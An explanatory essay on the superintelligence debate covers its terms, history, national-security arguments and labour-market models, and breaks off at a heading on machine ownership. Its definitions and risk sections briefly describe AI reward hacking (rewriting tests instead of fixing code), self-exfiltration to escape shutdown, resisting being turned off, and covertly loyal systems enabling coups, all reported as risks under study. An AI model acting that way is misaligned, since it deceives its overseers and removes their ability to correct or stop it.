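# Superintelligence, national security and livelihoods: the long-term scenarios of Max Tegmark and other longtermists, and the sceptics' replies

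## What superintelligence means, and the claims in dispute

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, but some researchers, philosophers and company executives expect that somebody will, perhaps within a few years. They think it would upset the balance of power between states and leave most people unable to earn a living. Others who know the technology just as well think these predictions are wrong, or roughly right but decades too early. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same few words for different predictions.

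### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. An employer could give one such system accounts to prepare, a lease to negotiate and a faulty program to fix, and get back roughly what a competent employee would have produced. A superintelligence would be far better than any person at almost all mental work, including programming, medical research, military planning and persuasion. Its lead would be like that of chess programs, which have for years been far stronger than every human player.

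People who say they believe in superintelligence can mean different things by it. In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) sorts people by whether they take seriously what AI can do today, the prospect that it will do a lot more, and the prospect that it will do approximately everything better than "you" within our natural lifetimes. Doing better than "you" is much easier than doing better than the best specialist in every field, but Mowshowitz's version also sets a deadline.

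The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" in a different sense. An executive order of 29 September 2026, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", with the same legal meaning. That meaning, set out in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it probably includes spam filters.

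Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Suppose a company's model finds a cheaper way to train models. The company uses that method to train its next model and spends the savings on making it more capable. The new model then finds the next improvement.

Someone can accept that this loop will happen and still doubt that it will lead to an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in capability that occurs when each round comes sooner than the last. If every round brings an improvement of the same size, the first takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total never passes two years (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). More generally, if each round takes r times as long as the last, and r is below 1, the total never passes 1/(1 − r) years. In practice, a physical limit such as the supply of chips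 would stop the rounds from shrinking to nothing, but a great deal could happen first. If r is exactly 1, progress is steady. If r is above 1, because the easy discoveries are made first, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff could be over before a parliament finished debating a law on human-level AI, while a slow one could last a couple of decades. The speed of takeoff is separate from the date at which human-level AI appears. Someone might not expect human-level AI until 2070 and still think superintelligence will follow within a few months.

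Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It fails when, for example, a programmer asks a model to get a faulty program through its tests, and the model rewrites the tests instead of fixing the fault. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that current training methods produce this sort of behaviour. Developers train models to get high scores, models can often get them by cheating, and penalties for cheating sometimes produce more skilful cheating.

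A misaligned AI system is mostly a nuisance as long as somebody can switch it off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace a system that acts against their wishes. An operator might, for example, cancel an AI agent's access but find that it has already copied itself to rented computers in several countries, which the operator cannot shut down.

Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist donor might fund work that slightly lowers the odds of a plague killing everyone, rather than a hospital that would certainly save hundreds, because she counts all the people who could live over the coming thousands of years. Longtermists are therefore interested in existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. But people can worry about superintelligence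 without being longtermists, for example because they expect it in 2030 and fear for their own children. A longtermist can also think superintelligence is a fantasy and work on pandemics instead.

### Where the idea came from

The founding argument comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good, in a paper usually dated to 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention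 people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument is weakest at the word "unquestionably". His premises support the claim that a machine could design a better machine. They don't establish whether the next improvement will be easier or harder to find than the last, and the explosion depends on that. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that records such predictions, correctly lists this one as a miss, but the argument itself gives no date and could still be right.

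For decades this stayed a minority interest. Max Tegmark helped bring it to the general public in the spring and summer of 2014. In March he and four others (the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist and Tegmark's wife) founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. On 1 May the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Tegmark, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, prompted by a Hollywood film about a machine intelligence. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

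At the time, Hawking and colleagues could point to self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the voice assistants on people's phones, so their argument relied heavily on extrapolation. They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the question. They named four, including the Future of Life Institute, then about two months old.

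The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that July, gave the fullest statement of the worry. Bostrom thought human-level AI might be years or centuries away, but he argued that superintelligence would probably follow it surprisingly quickly. He also argued that it would be very hard to control, even without malice, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources. His example is an AI whose only aim is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. It might try to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to help with the calculation, and it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

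Tegmark, born in Stockholm in 1967, is a physicist and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He made his name in cosmology with methods for extracting precise measurements from maps of the early universe's radiation and surveys of galaxies. After about 25 years of work on cosmology and quantum information, he turned to machine learning and AI safety. In 2017 he published *Life 3.0*, a book of scenarios for a world with advanced AI, and spoke on existential risk at the largest annual conference of the effective altruism movement, in which much longtermist thinking developed.

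He now wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and the institute he leads has had the money to campaign for a halt. The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

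### Three predictions that travel together

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he said in the same post that coming models could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human abilities and greatly speed up work in biology, weapons and economics, and that people might lose control of the result. These are separate predictions, but a reader who accepts the first can easily accept the rest without considering each one.

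The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the bundle into three claims, each combining a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale.

One disputed claim is that AI will soon improve itself. The claim has two parts. The first is that AI will take over more and more of the work of building AI, which few people who follow the field would now dispute. The second is that AI will do most of that work within a few years, and that the feedback will then make progress dramatically faster. How strong the feedback is and whether it lasts are empirical questions, and the measurements are recent.

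The next claim, imminent superintelligence, is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in Bostrom's example, while working with the company's model Claude. Williams reports that the proof has since passed independent verification and that it may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. But the claim covers virtually every cognitive task, and mathematics is one field, in which a computer can check the answers. Someone can be thoroughly impressed by the proof and still doubt that the same methods will soon do as well at running a company or negotiating a treaty.

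Even people who expect fast progress distinguish between these milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, puts the chance that a system able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also worries that others have begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

The last claim is imminent transformation, which holds that superintelligence would change how people live very shortly after arriving, perhaps with a century of technological progress in ten years or economic growth faster than any in history. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. The claim combines a direction, that very capable AI will eventually change nearly everything, with a speed, which depends on much besides AI, including how fast people can build factories, run clinical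 trials and rewrite laws.

Some of the three claims could be true and others false, so each step can be likely while the whole sequence is unlikely. Someone who puts 70 per cent on self-improvement within a few years, 70 per cent on superintelligence following quickly if that happens, and 70 per cent on rapid transformation after that should put only about 34 per cent on all three happening.

Different worries also depend on different claims. A government can fear a rival's superintelligence without accepting the transformation claim, because the rival could keep the system in its own data centres and use it for hacking and weapons design while shops and hospitals in both countries carried on as before. For most people to lose their livelihoods, AI has to spread into the shops and hospitals, but it might not have to be superintelligent, because AGI could be enough if it were cheap.

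Williams himself grants that AI capabilities are rising fast, sees no human ability that machines could not in principle reproduce, and is impatient with people who call today's systems fancy autocomplete. But he is broadly sympathetic to the view that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and changes to ordinary life more gradual than believers in rapid self-improvement expect. One of his reasons is that events on this scale hardly ever happen, so anyone who predicts that the largest and fastest transformation in history will start in the next few years needs extraordinary evidence. He admits that none of the arguments on his side is conclusive, and he thinks the chance that the other camp is right should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

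Agreement on direction matters a good deal even if he is right about speed. If what the believers expect in 2030 came in 2060 instead, people would still have to answer the questions about rival states, wages and control, but they would have thirty more years to do it.

Forecasts of how fast AI will advance have been both too early and too late, so everyone should be modest about making them. Good expected his machine before 2000. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, as Williams recounts, superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025.

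## The case that superintelligence would endanger national security

A state that had superintelligence to itself might be able to dominate every other state, and its rivals might attack it to prevent that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe both dangers in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has peaceful uses but can also kill huge numbers of people. They see danger from rival states, from terrorists and from AI systems that nobody can control.

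### How a lead in AI could become power over other states

In the past, a state's power depended largely on its wealth and the size of its population. Hendrycks and colleagues think it may come to depend on AI chips. An AI agent that can do a skilled worker's job needs chips to run on, so a country that buys more chips in effect adds workers. With enough chips and electricity, a country of ten million people could in principle run AI agents that do the work of a hundred million engineers.

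In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They treat this as an open question and point out that a country could also weaken itself by spending too much on the wrong kind of AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A state could gain it with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed an adversary's critical infrastructure. A government whose power grid, ports and banks had stopped working would still have its nuclear missiles, but it would have to choose between giving way and firing them, knowing that the attacker would probably fire back.

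A "strategic monopoly" would go further, because nuclear weapons would no longer protect any state except the one with the monopoly. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hit back after a first strike, so countries keep some of their weapons where an enemy can't easily find them, for example in submarines or on road-mobile launchers. AI might help an attacker find these weapons, by making the ocean "transparent" to sensors and by tracking the mobile launchers. It might also improve missile defence, so that the attacker could shoot down whatever survived. If a first strike destroyed 95 of an enemy's 100 missiles, the defences would only have to stop five.

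Pruet and colleagues illustrate how quickly submarines could lose their protection. They assume, rather than forecast, that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, navies would then have sensors otherwise expected in about 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and the last of them would not yet have gone on its first deployment. One possible route is new superconductors, which could make it practical to detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. AI has shown some promise in the search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

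Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would speed up military invention of every kind. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which in theory could do as much work as a million human researchers. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A country that was slightly ahead in AI could then end up far ahead in weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a country to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage.

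Terrorists could be dangerous without any such lead. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group guided by AI could make a pathogen, which would be far worse because it spreads by itself. They expect attackers to keep the advantage because scientists need time to develop a cure for a new disease, and the operators of power and water systems sometimes leave known software faults unfixed for years.

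Loss of control would threaten every country, including those with no advanced AI of their own. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton said a risk above three in a million would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more because they would think losing to a rival was worse.

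### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, published their own list of dangers in February 2025. It concerns AGI, so most of it could apply before anybody builds a superintelligence. A month later Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the list to a Senate subcommittee. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. The five problems are these:

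1. AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not launch one in return.
2. AGI might change the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it, for example by making it easier to find an enemy than to hide from one.
3. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes people with no expertise through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
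4. An AI system might become an independent actor in the world, pursuing aims its designers didn't intend and resisting attempts to turn it off.
5. The race to build AGI might make war more likely. States will act on what they believe about their rivals' progress, and they may be wrong.

Although a wonder weapon would favour the country that built AGI first, the broader change would help whichever country's armed forces learnt to use AGI best, and that might be a different country. Mitre told the senators that in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough. According to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that June, no such wonder weapon existed at the time.

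Mitre and Predd call these problems hard partly because a policy that helps with one can make another worse. In an interview with RAND, Mitre gave two examples. A crash programme to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project, makes sense if the only aim is to keep the United States ahead, but it might push China into racing, which would make the world less stable. A moratorium until somebody knows how to control AGI would deal with the danger of a rogue system, but China or another country might use the pause to get ahead.

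People who study the race disagree about whether it should go faster or slower. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because racing companies and countries neglect safety and security. They could both be right about the risk they describe. But Kreps's proposal requires rivals to be open with each other, and a close race gives them good reasons to keep secrets.

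### Why the race itself could start a war

A state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence has two reasons to attack. The rival may dominate it if the project succeeds, or may lose control of a system that endangers everyone if the project goes wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people have considered this sort of attack before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but did not attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders would be tempted again. They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had suggested. They argue that a huge computing site in the desert would be easy to spot by satellite, and that China would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

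An example with invented numbers shows when an attack could look worthwhile. Suppose a government rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of striking first, including any retaliation, at 30. Its chance of being dominated is p if it waits and 10 per cent if it strikes, because the rival might rebuild. The expected harm is 100 × p from waiting and 30 + (0.1 × 100) = 40 from striking, so striking looks better once p is above 40 per cent.

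Now suppose the government becomes more afraid of domination and rates the harm it would do at 300. The expected harm from waiting is then 300 × p, and from striking it is 30 + (0.1 × 300) = 60, so the government does better to strike once p is above 20 per cent. If p was 30 per cent all along, a government that would have waited now attacks only because it is more afraid, even though the rival's project may be no further along.

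In general, the threshold is the chance of domination that remains after a strike, plus the harm from striking divided by the harm from being dominated. A government that expected a strike to start a nuclear war might think striking as bad as being dominated. The threshold would then be above 100 per cent, so no chance of domination, however high, would justify an attack.

A real government wouldn't know these numbers. The political scientist Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability will depend on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it thought a rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons, even if no AI system could ever do that.

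Pruet and colleagues think the incentive to attack depends a good deal on how smoothly AI improves. If its benefits arrive gradually as countries spend more on it, a country that is behind would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If crossing some threshold brings a sudden, decisive advantage, that country has a much stronger reason to attack before its rival crosses it. The lagging country is also less likely to attack if it thinks it will have time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues think threats of sabotage could keep states from bidding for dominance, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which a later section examines.

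### The danger from a country's own leaders

A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers to guard the ministries, police to arrest her opponents and officials to keep collecting taxes. Any of them might disobey, and she has to consider that before she gives the order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this check on power. If AI systems can do these jobs, the president needs far fewer people to cooperate.

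The plotter might also be a general or the head of an AI company. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that the AI workforce in this scenario could be "singularly loyal" to one person, and that this loyalty could be hard to detect. An army might buy drone software that passed all its tests and still obeyed the developer in a crisis.

This danger depends on the state handing the jobs over to AI. It doesn't require AI that can defeat a nuclear power, and it might not even require superintelligence. Generals and legislators could refuse to hand over the jobs while they still had the power to do so, for example by insisting that people keep control of weapons. But Hendrycks and colleagues think armed forces will feel forced to automate, because an army without AI would be no match for one that had it. They also warn that AI surveillance could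 make a totalitarian regime "unshakable", in which case later generations might not be able to undo a successful coup.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument also makes a race for superintelligence harder to defend. Fearon argues that if AI could do almost anything, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. Racing to build it first would then make little sense. Someone who accepts the most extreme account of what superintelligence could do should probably want to stop everybody from building it, including their own side.

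### From an idea to a working weapon

The security case is weakest in its step from faster research to working weapons. Engineers have to test a new weapon, factories have to produce it, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weapon normally takes four years of research and eight years of everything else. If AI makes the research ten times faster, it takes about five months, but the whole project still takes nearly eight and a half years. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up testing, manufacture and training as well.

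It isn't even clear how much AI will speed up the research. Pruet and colleagues quote the chief executive of Microsoft, whose goal is to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI could slow science down by making flawed theories predict better, so that researchers keep them longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a large speed-up is getting stronger, but they admit that there are few measurements and no sound way to project them forward. The admission is more credible because their employer sells AI.

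Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI would end nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If it had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only about 37 per cent. A good plan would allow for some failures, but the attacker couldn't test whether it allowed for enough, and a single missed submarine could destroy several cities.

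The defender can also make the attacker's job harder. Fearon suggests using decoys, isolating command systems more strictly from outside networks, and keeping missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's submarine hunters couldn't reach them. Countries can also get around better missile defences, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A country that could no longer rely on its missiles might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Russia seems to have developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

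North Korea has a tiny economy compared with that of the United States and far fewer warheads, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that neither wonder weapons nor a large shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction.

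Defenders face delays too. If a country's nuclear deterrent depends on submarines that take decades to replace, a rival that needs ten years to develop sensors to find them could still do so before the country can replace them. Fearon thinks defenders would respond to such improvements, but he accepts that their speed would depend on politics and organisation. The period before they caught up could be dangerous, especially in a crisis.

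Software is the clearest exception to the argument from delay, because nobody has to build a factory to copy it. An AI system that found a flaw in an enemy's military networks might be able to exploit it within hours. Fearon accepts that a country that could disable its enemy's communications while keeping its own secure would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. AI that improved targeting, for instance, might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But an attacker could probably cut an enemy's nuclear forces off from their commanders only for a time, so to be safe it would still have to destroy the weapons. Subnuclear dominance is therefore considerably more plausible than a strategic monopoly.

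A believer in superintelligence can reply that people are bad judges of what a far greater intelligence could do, so Fearon's failure to see a way round these obstacles proves little. Fearon admits that his argument would fail against an AI that could control minds. But he names limits that ought to apply to any intelligence. If a general tosses a coin in private to decide where to attack, even a superintelligence can't predict the target, because it doesn't have the information.

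## The case that it would end most people's ability to earn a living

Most people live on wages, either their own or a family member's. If machines could do every job as well as people and for less money, employers would have little reason to keep paying those wages. Cheap AGI would be enough for this if it had robots for the physical work.

People have worried about machines taking their jobs since the Industrial Revolution, but wages in industrial countries are now many times higher than they were then. Anyone who raises the worry again has to explain why it would come true this time.

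### Why earlier machines raised wages

An excavator can dig as much as dozens of people with shovels, but somebody still has to drive it, plan the foundations and lay the bricks. When digging got cheaper, so did building, and the people who used to dig could move to tasks no machine could do. An hour of that work then produced more than before.

*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, describes the economist Anton Korinek's framework. In this framework, land was the scarce input before industrialisation. Labour was the scarce input afterwards, because a factory owner could order more looms but not more weavers. AI would end that scarcity, since a company could add AI workers by building a data centre.

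Suppose, for example, that each unit of a product takes an hour of task A and an hour of task B, and that 100 workers can do either. With 50 on each task, they make 50 units an hour and earn 0.5 units each.

Then somebody invents a machine that does task A, which is half the work, at a cost of 0.05 units an hour. All 100 workers move to B, and output doubles to 100 units. The machines cost 100 × 0.05 = 5 units, which leaves 95 for the workers, or 0.95 each, nearly double their previous wage.

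Now somebody invents a machine that does task B, also for 0.05 an hour. No employer will pay a worker more than that, and there is no task C to move to. The wage falls to 0.05, a tenth of what workers earned before there were any machines. Cheaper goods don't make up for this, because the wage in this example is already measured in goods.

The example assumes that the machines work as well as people, that customers don't care who did the work, and that nobody thinks up new tasks that only people can do. Above all, it assumes that there are enough machines that anyone can hire another hour of machine work for 0.05.

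If there were only ten machines for task A, 45 workers would still have to do A alongside them. An hour of A would still be worth 0.5, so the machines' owners could charge that much and the workers would gain nothing. Similarly, if machines could do both tasks but were the only thing in short supply, any two hours of work would make one unit, whether machines or workers did them, and each hour would earn 0.5. The workers' wage would fall from 0.95 to 0.5, which is bad but much less severe than a fall to 0.05.

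For the wage to fall to 0.05, something other than machines must be scarce. Suppose each unit also needs a site, and there are 1,000 sites. While workers make at most 100 units an hour, most sites go unused, so they are free. Once plentiful machines can do everything, their owners want every site and bid the rent up to 0.9 units an hour, which is what remains of each unit after paying for two hours of machine time. Two workers making a unit by hand must pay the same rent, which leaves them 0.1 to share. Output is now 1,000 units an hour, of which the workers get 5.

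### A race between automation and investment

Economists have worked out more realistic versions. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) replaces the two tasks with many, ordered by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a spreadsheet is near the bottom, and walking over uneven ground is much higher, although people do it without thinking. As computing power grows, machines can do more of the tasks.

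Each newly automated task makes production cheaper, which raises the value of the work people still do. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. The first effect is larger initially, but the second eventually outweighs it. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Soon afterwards they drop by about 85 per cent, with no warning in the earlier wage trend.

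Investment can delay the drop. In their model, labour stays scarce as long as the ratio of capital to labour is higher than the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. When machines can do half the tasks, one unit of capital per worker is enough, as with the 100 machines in the example. At 90 per cent it takes nine units, and at 99 per cent, 99. If automation outpaces investment, wages can collapse even while there are still tasks that only people can do.

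The long-run result depends on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. The brain is finite, so there may be a hardest task it can do. If there is, wages collapse once machines can do that task too, however much people save. But if there are always harder tasks left, wages can rise for ever, provided automation isn't too fast. On Korinek and Suh's figures, wages can keep growing even if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by up to 18 per cent a year.

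They simulate four cases:

- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep up.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task goes. Output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year.
- If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

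The figures of 20 and five years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. When wages collapse, they fall to what they would be with no automation at all. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that is a little over a third of the initial wage.

Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions to their model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when automation is slow and there are always human tasks left. If AI also speeds up research, everything becomes more productive, and wages can recover after the collapse. Output in that version becomes infinite within a finite time, which is impossible, and Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to prevent it. Their work gives good reasons to think that labour would lose its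 special scarcity, but it doesn't settle how poor workers would be, because they haven't modelled both effects together.

### When wages depend on the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AGI has arrived, that enough computing power can do any job, using robots where necessary, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

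He separates work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy and doing science, from work it could grow without, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. He calls the first kind bottleneck work and shows that machines eventually do all of it, though people may work alongside them. People may keep some of the second kind because it isn't worth using scarce computing power on.

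An hour of work is then worth what the computing power it saves could have produced elsewhere. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of computing to do what an accountant does in an hour, and each unit could otherwise produce two cents' worth of goods. The accountant earns $20 an hour. If she asks for $25, her employer would save money by using a computer instead. Jobs that nobody automates pay less than the value of the computing needed to do them, because otherwise somebody would automate those jobs.

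Labour's share of income tends to zero, but wages need not. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing power. If the economy also has 100 units of computing power, workers get half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they get 1 per cent. Each worker still earns exactly as much as before, and the growth has gone to the owners of computing power.

Restrepo even argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before automation, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce things the old way, just as the 100 workers in the example could make 50 units by themselves. But he admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce inputs, which is how the wage in the example fell to 0.05.

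The comparison is also less comforting because, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, today's economy is already partly automated. A worker whose income falls from 0.95 to 0.5 is no poorer than her ancestors were without machines, but she has lost nearly half her income. Thompson and colleagues therefore consider it "much less assured" that AGI would benefit workers.

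How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate each kind of work gradually, giving workers time to move to other work. If chips are plentiful and only the software is missing, a well-paid translator's earnings might fall almost overnight to no more than the cost of running a program that does the same job.

### Where people might keep an advantage

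Some work may be valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is a large part of what spectators pay to see. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) adds therapists, who choose to be with a client and are accountable for what they do, and potters, whose customers value signs of a particular person's effort.

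Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as people think. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh are more hopeful about what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. But people would have to keep preferring human judges even after AI judges had proved fairer, and the lost output would grow until it was nearly everything the economy could have produced.

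It is also unclear how many people could live on this kind of work. If most customers had lost their own wages, potters and therapists would depend on what the owners of land and machines wanted to buy. *Human-Provenance Verification* also warns that a premium for human care might not reach the women, migrants and people on low incomes who do much of today's care work.

A more general argument for optimism comes from trade. A country that is worse at making everything can still gain by trading with a better one, because the better one has a limited number of workers. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version with humans and ants. However clever AI becomes, using it for one job means not using it for another, so leaving some work to less capable creatures could still be worthwhile.

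This shows that human work would be worth something, but not that it would be worth enough to live on. An hour of machine time might cost less than the food and housing a person needs. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, quote the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who takes the trade argument seriously but still guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. He did not derive these odds from a model.

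Scarce computing power would protect wages for longer. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. The computers together would then equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. The estimates for the brain are very rough, and companies are building data centres quickly. But Thompson and colleagues note that the yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. If chips and software stop getting more efficient, each extra unit of computing will cost as much as the last, and people may remain cheaper for many tasks.

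Physical work could also remain a source of income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model so that manual tasks are much harder to automate than mental ones. Labour's share of income then settles at about half while manual tasks still need people, and reaches zero by year 100 if machines eventually take those over too. The date depends on assumptions, including growth in computing power of about 22 per cent a year, but the long period when labour's share is about half resembles the stage of the example in which machines can do A and only people can do B.

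That stage was good for workers, all of whom could do B. But a real accountant can't become an electrician in a week, and if millions of office workers try to retrain at once, they will compete with each other and with the electricians. In each scenario to 2030 in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, employment moves out of mental work, wages there grow more slowly than they would without AI, and wages elsewhere grow faster. Korinek and Suh show that if workers differ in skill, this could end with a shrinking group that machines can't yet replace earning more and more while everybody else's wages collapse.

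Even a small amount of human work could in principle bring in a lot of income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) compares how fast human tasks disappear with how fast AI makes people more productive in the tasks that remain. If nine-tenths of the tasks disappeared and the rest became ten times as valuable, total labour income would stay roughly the same. But that income might go to a few specialists, in which case most people would need another source of income.

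### Who would own the machines

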